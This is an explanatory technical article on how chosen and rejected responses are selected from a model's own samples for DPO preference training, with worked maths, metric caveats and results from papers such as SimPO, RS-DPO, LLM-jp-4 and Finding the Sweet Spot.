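# Choosing chosen and rejected responses for preference optimisation from a model's own samples

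## How a model learns from pairs of its own outputs

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate existing responses. Preference optimisation instead trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

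Human labellers traditionally supplied the marks, which is slow and expensive. Many developers now have the model write both responses and a program mark them. A model can produce hundreds of responses to the same prompt, but only two go into a pair. Researchers have tried many rules for choosing them, such as pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored, picking two at random, or pairing the output of a careful search with a random draw.

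### From one prompt to one preference pair

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of this news item: "Millbrook council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the town's library in March. Residents have asked for a review." The model generates a candidate pool, say eight summaries. A scorer, if there is one, gives each summary a number. The scorer may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer) or an automatic measure of accuracy. The selection rule then takes two summaries from the pool, and a training step adjusts the model's weights.

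The order of these steps varies. Best-versus-worst pairs the highest-scored candidate with the lowest-scored, so it needs scores for the whole pool first. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) select pairs before labelling them. The current model generates several responses per prompt, a selector picks some of the possible pairs, and a judge model then marks the better response in each. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs, so labelling only one takes much less judging than labelling them all. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) use no scores and label each summary as chosen or rejected according to how the model generated it.

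Pipelines also differ in when they sample the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method used in nearly all the experiments discussed below. The original recipe sampled the responses once, before training began. Online versions sample new responses from the current model during training. Responses are on-policy when the model being trained, or a very recent version of it, generated them. The argument for on-policy data, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that training then acts on the token sequences the model actually produces. Not every developer uses on-policy data. Lambert notes that the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from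 a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and random sampling

To write a summary, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into text. For example, a model that has written "The library will" might give "close" a probability of 0.5, "shut" 0.4 and "reopen" 0.1. After "close", the next word is "soon" with probability 0.4, "early" with 0.3 or "permanently" with 0.3. After "shut", it is "permanently" with 0.9 or "soon" with 0.1.

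Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it writes "close soon", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step. With k = 2 it keeps both "close" and "shut", so it finds "shut permanently", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this more probable sequence because it drops "shut" at the first step. Beam search also produces a ranked list, in which "close soon" comes second here. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used the top two entries of such a list as a pair in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*.

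Both methods are deterministic, so they return the same text each time they run on the same prompt. A large candidate pool therefore needs random sampling, which draws each token according to its probability. With sampling, the library would reopen in one run in ten. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes how often that happens. The model outputs a number called a logit for each token, and sampling divides every logit by τ before converting the logits into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

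| Next word | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| shut | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| reopen | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Low temperatures bring sampling close to greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten the distribution, which makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of these where the toy example has one. Choi and colleagues sampled one of their models at an extreme temperature of 5 to get rejected summaries. Their rule relied on the tendency of beam search output to stay closer to the source.

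### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a reward model on human comparisons and then trained the language model to maximise the reward r minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A parameter β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The model that maximises reward minus penalty gives each response y to a prompt x the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

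Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around and expressed the reward through the model's own probabilities. They then put it into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all. For a single preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

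```
loss = −log σ( β · (h_w − h_l) )

h_w = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
h_l = log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

Here y_w is the chosen response (w for winner), y_l the rejected one, and π the model in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two h terms are log-ratios: each gives the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is

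```
gradient = −β · σ( β · (h_l − h_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )
```

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the model corrects the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

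Suppose β is 0.1, and the model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. At the start the model equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The weight is σ(0) = 0.5, so the gradient for each log-probability has a magnitude of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the update raises the chosen one and lowers the rejected one. If the two log-probabilities could move freely, a step of size 20 would raise the chosen summary's to −19 and lower the rejected one's to −23. The log-ratios would then be +1 and −1, and the loss would drop to −log σ(0.1 × 2) = 0.598.

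Suppose the update had instead left the chosen summary at −25 and the rejected one at −29. The log-ratios are then −5 and −7. Their difference is again 2, so the loss is still 0.598, although the chosen summary has become about 150 times less probable than it was. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on whether either response has become more likely.

This happens in practice because the same weights produce both log-probabilities, so they cannot move fully independently. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell over a whole test set after DPO. The effect is not always harmful, but the lost probability moves to other outputs. In the single-token experiments of *Unintentional Unalignment*, when the chosen and rejected tokens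 were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one. This is a reason for some care with rules that pair near-identical texts.

The loss also does not use the scores. It treats a pair scored 9 and 1 the same as a pair scored 5.1 and 5.0, which Lambert lists among DPO's weaknesses. In standard DPO, a reward model can therefore influence training only through the rule for selecting pairs and through which response is marked chosen and which rejected.

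### Which model minimises the loss

Imagine that training could run until the loss reached its minimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what the model would look like. Let p_w(y|x) be the probability that the chosen response to prompt x is y, and p_l(y|x) the probability that the rejected response is y. If the pipeline draws the two independently of each other, the minimising model is

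```
π(y|x) ∝ ( p_w(y|x) / p_l(y|x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)
```

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". A response gains if it turns up more often among the chosen than among the rejected, and loses in the opposite case.

Pan and colleagues prove this by taking the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's probabilities. There is a shorter route. Fix a prompt and take any two responses, a and b. Because the draws are independent, a appears as chosen with b as rejected with probability p_w(a) · p_l(b), and the reverse happens with probability p_w(b) · p_l(a). As far as these two responses are concerned, DPO is an ordinary yes-or-no prediction of which one carries the chosen mark, and the loss for such a prediction is smallest when the predicted odds equal the true odds. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*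 (2025) states this matching condition for preference data in general. Writing h(y) for the log-ratio of a response y, it becomes

```
β · ( h(a) − h(b) ) = log( p_w(a)/p_l(a) ) − log( p_w(b)/p_l(b) )
```

Setting h(y) to (1/β) · log(p_w(y)/p_l(y)) plus a constant satisfies the condition for every pair of responses. Exponentiating h(y) and multiplying by the reference model then gives the formula. The derivation also requires every response to have a nonzero probability of appearing as the chosen response and as the rejected one, since otherwise the ratio is zero or undefined.

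If a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, β = 1 doubles its weight relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the weight is multiplied by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, so even slight differences between the two distributions would have very large effects if training reached the minimum, though it normally stops far short of that.

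If both responses were drawn at random and the marks were also assigned at random, p_w and p_l would be identical, their ratio would be 1 everywhere, and the model would not change. Random selection teaches the model something only because a judge marks the pair afterwards. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the reference model cancels and the result is p_w, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses and does no better. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and they went on to test the idea. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation from a different theory and solves it for the rejected responses. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the ideal rejected responses follow π_ref · (π_ref/π*)^β, where π* is the target model. The rejected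 responses should therefore over-represent whatever the target model would say less often than the reference model.

The formula makes the strong assumption that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Best-versus-worst selection breaks this assumption because both responses come from the same pool and the score fixes their order. If the scorer always ranks a above b, the pair never occurs in the reverse order, so the true odds are infinite and the loss has no minimum. The loss keeps falling as long as training pushes the two responses apart. For such rules, the formula gives the direction of the change but not the end point.

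When a slightly inconsistent judge picks the winner of each pair, the odds that response a beats response b depend only on the judge, however the pair was drawn and however often it comes up. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal outcome for certain losses does not depend on the sampling either. They call this invariance fragile. For IPO, a close relative of DPO, they prove that under some preferences with a clear order from best to worst, the best response can still end up in any position except last, depending only on which responses the sampler favours. Training sets are also finite, and Pan and colleagues show that a good response that never appears in the data gets no push from the DPO loss, though their proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which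 is not true of a neural network.

### What the experiments measure

Faithfulness, fluency and overall quality are easy to confuse, but the library item shows how they differ. "Millbrook council voted 7–4 to close the library in March" is fluent, and it is faithful because the source supports all of it. "Millbrook council voted unanimously to close the library in March, saving £2 million a year" is just as fluent but unfaithful, because the unanimity and the saving are invented. "Council library Millbrook close 7–4 vote March" is arguably faithful but not fluent. Overall quality is a single judgement of the whole text, and it can differ from both faithfulness and fluency. "A council held a vote on Tuesday" is faithful and fluent but nearly useless, while a hurried reader might well pick the version with the £2 million because it has more detail.

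AlignScore is the main automatic measure of faithfulness in the summarisation experiments. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, the method splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. A trained model rates how well each chunk supports each sentence, and AlignScore averages the best rating for each sentence. Because of this averaging, adding a harmless sentence can raise the score without fixing an error. For example, a summary consisting of one false sentence rated 0.3 scores 0.64 once a harmless sentence rated 0.98 is added. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that, for most of the measures they tested, appending random sentences from the source often raised the score as much as correcting the mistake did. They also found that AlignScore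 was too sensitive to rewording that didn't change the facts. Most of the experiments use one-sentence summaries, which leave little room for padding.

FactCC is cruder, using a single classifier to judge whether the whole summary follows from the source, without locating the error. The two measures can differ greatly. Ye and colleagues report that before any preference optimisation, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 89.6 on AlignScore and 30.9 on FactCC (both out of 100) when summarising Reddit posts. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five newer faithfulness measures on 11 datasets and found them inconsistent with one another and biased against heavily paraphrased text. Selecting responses with a measure that has this bias would favour summaries that copy from the source.

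BARTScore is the log-probability that BART, an older summarisation model, assigns to the summary given the source. Values are negative, and closer to zero is better. Text that is more predictable from the source scores higher, so a plausible falsehood can score well. Choi and colleagues classify it as a measure of relevance to the source, but Ye and colleagues classify it as a measure of coherence. Its values also can't be compared between papers. For GPT-J on Reddit posts after SFT, Choi and colleagues report −1.25 and Ye and colleagues report −3.69.

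ROUGE-L compares a summary with one written by a person, without using the source. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, divided by the length of the human summary. If the human summary is "Millbrook library to close in March", then "Millbrook library to reopen in March" matches five of its six words and scores 0.83. Human summaries also contain errors, so a fall in ROUGE-L after training for faithfulness does not necessarily mean that the summaries got worse.

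For general instructions, where there is no source to check against, most experiments report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval, a common test, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. Its original win rate favoured longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that telling GPT-4 Turbo to be more detailed raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the figure to 22.9%. The paper corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then setting the length difference to zero. With this correction, the win rates for the same prompts range only from 41.9% to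 51.6%. The correction does not remove the judge's other biases, such as those towards lists or text that resembles its own.

Human judges are not a safe standard for faithfulness either. Choi and colleagues stress that people often overlook factual errors when giving an overall preference. Model judges can also rely on their own knowledge instead of the source. In tests by Ramprasad and Wallace, a prompted GPT model was the hardest measure to fool with padding, but when the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, against 0.2% with ordinary sources. A good win rate can also hide a loss of other abilities. Some of the models that Oh and colleagues trained beat their starting point according to a weak judge but lost accuracy on standard benchmarks. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the same scorer selects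 the pairs and grades the trained model, because the model may have learned little more than what that scorer rates highly.

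## Highest-scored against lowest-scored samples, from the first tests to LLM-jp-4

Pairing the highest-scored sample with the lowest-scored one is the usual way to build a preference pair from a model's own samples. If eight summaries of the library item score 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, the summary that scored 9 becomes the chosen response, the one that scored 2 becomes the rejected response, and the other six go unused.

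Pairing the highest-scored sample with the lowest-scored one gives the widest reward margin in the pool, which makes it less likely that the scorer has ranked the pair the wrong way round. The chosen response also improves as the pool grows. On average, the best of n samples outscores n/(n + 1) of the responses the model would write for that prompt, or 80% for four samples, 83% for five and 94% for sixteen.

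### The outcome that the rule implies

According to the formula for the ideal DPO model, training multiplies each response's original probability by (p_w/p_l)^(1/β). For best-versus-worst, this ratio takes a simple form. Let F be a response's score percentile, meaning the probability that a fresh sample from the model scores lower. Assume that there are no ties, and that the chosen response is the best of one batch of n samples and the rejected response the worst of a separate batch of n. A response is the best of its batch if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability F^(n−1). It is the worst if they all score higher, which has probability (1 − F)^(n−1). It could occupy any of the n places in the batch, so

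```
p_w(y|x) = n · π_ref(y|x) · F^(n−1)
p_l(y|x) = n · π_ref(y|x) · (1 − F)^(n−1)

p_w / p_l = ( F / (1 − F) )^(n−1)
```

With β = 1, this ratio is the factor by which a response's weight changes:

| Score percentile F | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 729 | 6,561 |

A more typical β of 0.1 raises every entry to the tenth power. The factors also grow without limit as F approaches 1. With five samples, a model at the minimum would write almost only the few responses the scorer rates highest, including any that score well only because of a flaw in the scorer.

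In practice both responses come from the same batch. This leaves the separate distributions p_w and p_l unchanged but changes how the responses are paired. With separate batches, the rejected response sometimes outscores the chosen one, because every sample in the second batch beats every sample in the first. The probability of this is 1 in 6 for n = 2 and 1 in 252 for n = 5. These reversed pairs push the model the other way and keep the optimum finite. They never occur in a single batch, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the difference between the two log-ratios, d, grows. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 at d = 10, 0.0067 at d = 50 and 0.000045 at d = 100. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that DPO is a form of logistic regression. Statisticians call this problem separation, where the data contain no exceptions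 to a pattern and the best-fitting coefficient is therefore infinite.

In practice the gradient becomes very small long before that. Its weight, σ(−βd), falls to 1% at d = 46 when β is 0.1 and at d = 9.2 when β is 0.5. A higher β therefore still restrains the model, although it no longer sets a definite end point.

### Early tests with 8 to 64 samples

Liu and colleagues took both responses in each pair from a pool shifted towards higher scores, rather than pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest. For each prompt, they drew 64 responses from a T5 model with 770 million parameters, scored them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model and kept eight. They chose the eight by statistical rejection sampling, which accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. They set this β to 0.5,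 separately from the β in the loss, so a response one point below r_max has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass. A β near zero would keep the eight highest-scored responses, while a very large one would keep eight at random. They then split the eight into four pairs and used the reward model to label the better response in each.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a PaLM 2-L judge preferred the rejection-sampling model's output to the reference text 71.9% of the time. The model trained on pairs from eight ordinary samples scored 69.0%, and the one trained on an existing set of human-labelled pairs scored 67.7%. On dialogue, the scores were 41.0%, 39.6% and 24.0% in the same order. Human raters who compared summaries from all three models also ranked the rejection-sampling model first, choosing it in 48% of cases, but they chose the model trained on human-labelled pairs more often than the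 ordinary-sample model (21% against 10%).

The same early experiments suggest that selecting too strongly for score can make results worse. In one variant, the winners of the first four pairs were paired against each other in further rounds, so high-scored responses appeared in more pairs. This raised the Reddit win rate from 92.37% to 93.35% according to the reward model that had labelled the pairs, but lowered it from 71.86% to 71.69% according to the PaLM judge. Keeping only the top-scored responses (a sampler β of 0) also did worse than the softer setting of 0.5, even when scored by the reward model.

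Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared best-versus-worst pairs with best-versus-random pairs in *RS-DPO*. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B after SFT and scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Best-versus-random used the same chosen response as best-versus-worst but took the rejected one at random from the other 15. They used about 10,300 helpfulness prompts from Anthropic and 12,193 WebGPT questions. MT-Bench is GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 10, of answers to 80 two-turn questions. The AlpacaEval column is the win rate on 300 questions against an older OpenAI model, without length control.

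| Training pairs | Anthropic: MT-Bench | Anthropic: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Pairs supplied with the dataset | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| Best-versus-random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| Best-versus-worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| All pairs with a wide enough margin | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

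Pan and colleagues later cited this experiment as a case where best-versus-worst and best-versus-random performed similarly. That is a fair reading of the AlpacaEval results, which have standard errors of about 2.6 points and a different leading rule on each dataset. It doesn't match the MT-Bench results, where best-versus-random scored lower both times and even fell below the starting model. Khaki and colleagues judged best-versus-worst the better rule, because a random draw can select a good response as the rejected one. The evidence supports their judgement but doesn't settle the question, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and its scores have no error estimates.

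Best-versus-random and best-versus-worst score surprisingly close on AlpacaEval, given how different their ideal outcomes are. If the rejected response is a random draw from a separate batch, p_w/p_l is n·F^(n−1), which is at most n. With 16 samples and β = 1, a response at the 90th percentile would gain a factor of 3.3 under best-versus-random and about 200 trillion under best-versus-worst. Training evidently stopped far short of the ideal outcome for best-versus-worst.

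The method that Khaki and colleagues proposed, shown in the last row of the table, keeps every pair whose reward margin passes a threshold, here 1.73 points, so one prompt can supply many pairs. On the Anthropic prompts this gave 32,640 pairs instead of 10,300. They report that the advantage on MT-Bench remained when they cut the number of pairs to match. The threshold needed tuning, however. Loosening it to 1.39 points raised AlpacaEval to 79.7% on the Anthropic prompts but lowered MT-Bench to 5.36.

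### Ranking translations by their agreement with each other

Samples can also be scored without a reward model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ranked a model's sampled translations by minimum Bayes risk, which scores each one by its average similarity to all the samples for that sentence. If most samples say that the council will close the library and one says that the council will reopen it, that one ranks near the bottom. The method needs no human translation, but it fails when the model usually makes the same mistake, because translations with the mistake then resemble most of the samples and score well.

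The similarity measure was BLEURT, a trained metric for translations. Yang and colleagues sampled 8, 16 or 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and compared four ways of turning the ranking into pairs. The scores below are BLEURT scores for Chinese-to-English news translation. Before DPO, BLOOMZ scored 59.6 and a version tuned for translation scored 60.3.

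| Pairs taken from the ranking | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best with middle, and middle with worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Each rank with the next | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Ranks 2, 4 or 8 places apart | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Using one pair per sentence, the highest-scored sample against the lowest, did about as well as any other method. Pairing each sample with the next one in rank did worst, and with 32 samples it lost nearly all the benefit despite supplying 31 pairs per sentence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model should not have to learn to distinguish between translations of almost equal rank.

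At the start of training every pair has the same weight, and each translation in the middle of the ranking is rejected in one pair and chosen in the next, so its two contributions to the gradient cancel. Summed over the sentence, the first update is therefore exactly the one that best-versus-worst would give. Later updates differ because each of the 31 pairs keeps contributing to the gradient until its own gap is wide. If every neighbouring gap reached the width at which a single pair stops affecting training, the gap between the best and worst translations would be 31 times that width.

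An important weakness of the table is that Yang and colleagues used BLEURT both to rank the training data and to grade the results. In a separate test of β, they also measured BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET, another trained metric. With β = 0.1, BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5, but the model began to repeat itself, and BLEU dropped from 16.4 to 9.9 and COMET from 77.0 to 71.3. With β = 0.7, BLEU held at 16.4 and COMET rose to 77.7, but BLEURT reached only 63.3, so a comparison by BLEURT alone would have favoured the worse model.

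### Five samples per prompt

*SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, helped make it standard to use a small pool of samples. In its on-policy experiments, an instruction-tuned model generates five responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 prompts. A ranking model called PairRM then ranks the responses, and the best is paired with the worst. The paper also proposes a loss, likewise called SimPO, as an alternative to DPO. It drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and requires the chosen response to lead by a set margin. This way of building pairs works with either loss, and later experiments often combine it with ordinary DPO. Five samples per prompt is far fewer than the 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), where pairing the best with the worst stopped being the best choice.

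In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the five-sample recipe fixed and varied the prompts. They scored ten sampled responses to each prompt with a reward model and treated prompts with low mean scores as hard. They trained one model on pairs from the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback and compared it with models trained on the same number of prompts drawn from the rest. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, and those for easier prompts are averages over three draws.

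| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still helped, but they helped the first two models less. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on all of them. Tulu's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. The 30% cut-off came from trying several values on the same benchmark, which inflates these gains. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark, the gains were smaller, from 38.8% to 40.1% for Tulu and from 21.2% to 23.1% for Mistral.

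Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the capacity of the model being trained, which fits the absence of a gap for the stronger Llama. They also tested another explanation on Tulu, that five attempts at a hard prompt rarely include one good enough to be the chosen response. They drew 20 samples for each hard prompt and, separately, took the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither change beat ordinary training on the full set by more than a trivial amount, and one version of the second cut the win rate to 26.1%.

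The mean score may not measure difficulty. A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so its scores need not be comparable between prompts. A low mean could reflect a type of question on which the reward model gives all responses low scores. However, Xiao and colleagues checked the measure against GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and when both were sorted into four groups, they matched in more than 85% of cases. The measure also depends partly on the model, as the difficulty rankings for two models had a correlation of 0.68.

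### How the rule can reward length

Many scorers give longer answers higher marks than they deserve. Pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored samples magnifies this bias because it takes both ends of the ranking. Suppose the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 with their scores. If both are normally distributed, the chosen response will be longer than the rejected one by an average of 34 tokens in a pool of two, 62 in a pool of four and 106 in a pool of sixteen. Training on these pairs then teaches the model to favour longer answers, whatever other differences the pairs have.

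In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Tulu's answers were 89% longer after training on the easier prompts, and Mistral's were 27% longer. The experiments don't isolate the cause of the increase. Tulu's raw win rate rose by 21.2 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 11.4, so correcting for length removed nearly half of the apparent improvement. Some of the extra length may have improved the answers.

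### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule in a full development pipeline for two open Japanese language models. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only about 4 billion for each token. Both write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. DPO follows SFT as the last stage of training, with a separate set of pairs for each model.

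For each prompt, the SFT model generates four responses at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then rates most responses for helpfulness on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10, and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. It is instructed to focus on the final answer and not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning.

With four responses and whole-number scores, ties are common. If several responses share the top score, the pipeline picks one at random as the chosen response. If several share the bottom score, it picks up to two as rejected responses, so a prompt can yield two pairs. It then keeps helpfulness pairs only if the top score is above 6 and the margin is at least 2, and safety pairs only if the top score is above 3 and the margin is at least 1.

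| Helpfulness scores | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 4 | One pair: 9 with 4 |
| 9, 9, 5, 5 | Two pairs: one of the 9s with each 5 |
| 8, 7, 7, 7 | None, because the margin is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | None, because the best response is not above 6 |

Requiring a top score above 6 removes prompts on which all four of the model's responses failed. This is similar to dropping hard prompts, but it uses the best score instead of the mean. The margin requirement removes prompts on which all four responses were about equally good, including many of the pairs that the judge might have ranked the other way on a second reading.

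The last filter drops any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes the most extreme cases but not the length bias, because the chosen response could still be 40% longer in every remaining pair. Length also affects the loss, because Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sum the log-probabilities over all tokens instead of averaging them as *SimPO* does.

These steps left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Training went through them twice in batches of 256, or about 1,200 updates for the smaller model. β was 0.5, well above the usual range. The pairs come from single batches and have no finite optimum, so the model stays near its starting point because of the high β and the short run.

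It is unknown how much this stage achieved, because the published evaluation covers only the finished models, not the SFT versions. There is also no comparison with and without the length filter. With medium reasoning effort, the finished 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model scored 7.54 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench and 7.79 on the English one, against 7.33 and 7.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The LLM-jp-4 model's scores reflect all of its training, including SFT on answers written largely by gpt-oss-120b, which later judged the pairs.

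## Twenty-one ways to pair 200 samples, compared by score

*Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that when the best sample was paired with the worst, the trained models mostly stagnated or got worse as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples. This happened even though the best of 200 samples outscores 99.5% of responses on average, compared with 83% for the best of five, and the reward margin between best and worst more than doubles. The problem was the choice of rejected response.

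The researchers trained four models on prompts from UltraFeedback. Two were the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they first put through SFT on 200,000 dialogues. The other two were the developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The ArmoRM reward model scored the samples, and each DPO run went through its pairs once. β was 0.01 for every model except the instruction-tuned Mistral, where it was 0.1. The researchers evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval, so ArmoRM was not also used to grade them.

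### Best-versus-worst with larger pools

These are the length-controlled win rates of the instruction-tuned Llama after training on best-versus-worst pairs:

| Samples per prompt | Average position of the worst sample | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.56 SD below the mean | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 SD below | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 SD below | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 SD below | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.75 SD below | 43.1% |
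| 400 | 2.97 SD below | 42.0% |

The middle column is in standard deviations (SD) and assumes that the scores for a prompt are normally distributed. The positions come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which calculates how far the largest of n normal draws is above the mean on average. The smallest is equally far below it.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first five samples. The instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly and then declined, the Mistral base model declined much as the instruction-tuned Llama did, and the Llama base model went up and down without a trend. Sampling 200 responses for each of about 61,000 prompts means generating about 12 million texts, so even a flat result means a lot of extra computation for no improvement.

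### Pairs from seven points of the distribution

To find out which part of the pair was at fault, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each prompt's 200 scores. They then took seven responses: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs above and below it. If the scores for the library item had a mean of 6 and an SD of 1, they would pick the summaries closest to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, plus the two extremes.

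Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scored response in each pair is always the chosen one. The researchers built a separate training set for each of the 21 pairings and trained all four models on each set, producing 84 trained models. Because the SD is calculated separately for each prompt, a pair with one response two SD above the mean and the other two SD below it can still have a tiny reward margin if all the responses to that prompt have similar scores. The researchers did not apply a minimum margin like the one used for LLM-jp-4.

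The best results came from rejecting the response at −2 SD and choosing either the one at +2 SD or the highest-scored one. Choosing the one at +2 SD worked best in most cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it gave a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 48.12% for the highest-scored response. Choosing the response at +2 SD but rejecting the one at +1 SD gave only 34.63%.

The paper describes 48.18% as about three points better than the conventional method, best-versus-worst from five samples, which scored 45.23%. Best-versus-worst from the same 200 samples scored 43.11%, about five points below 48.18%.

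If scores are normally distributed, only about five of 200 responses fall more than two SD below the mean. Rejecting roughly the fifth-worst response instead of the worst was therefore enough to gain five points. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the rejected response matters little.

The researchers repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt, again on the instruction-tuned Llama:

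| Rejected response | Highest-scored as chosen | +2 SD as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| −2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
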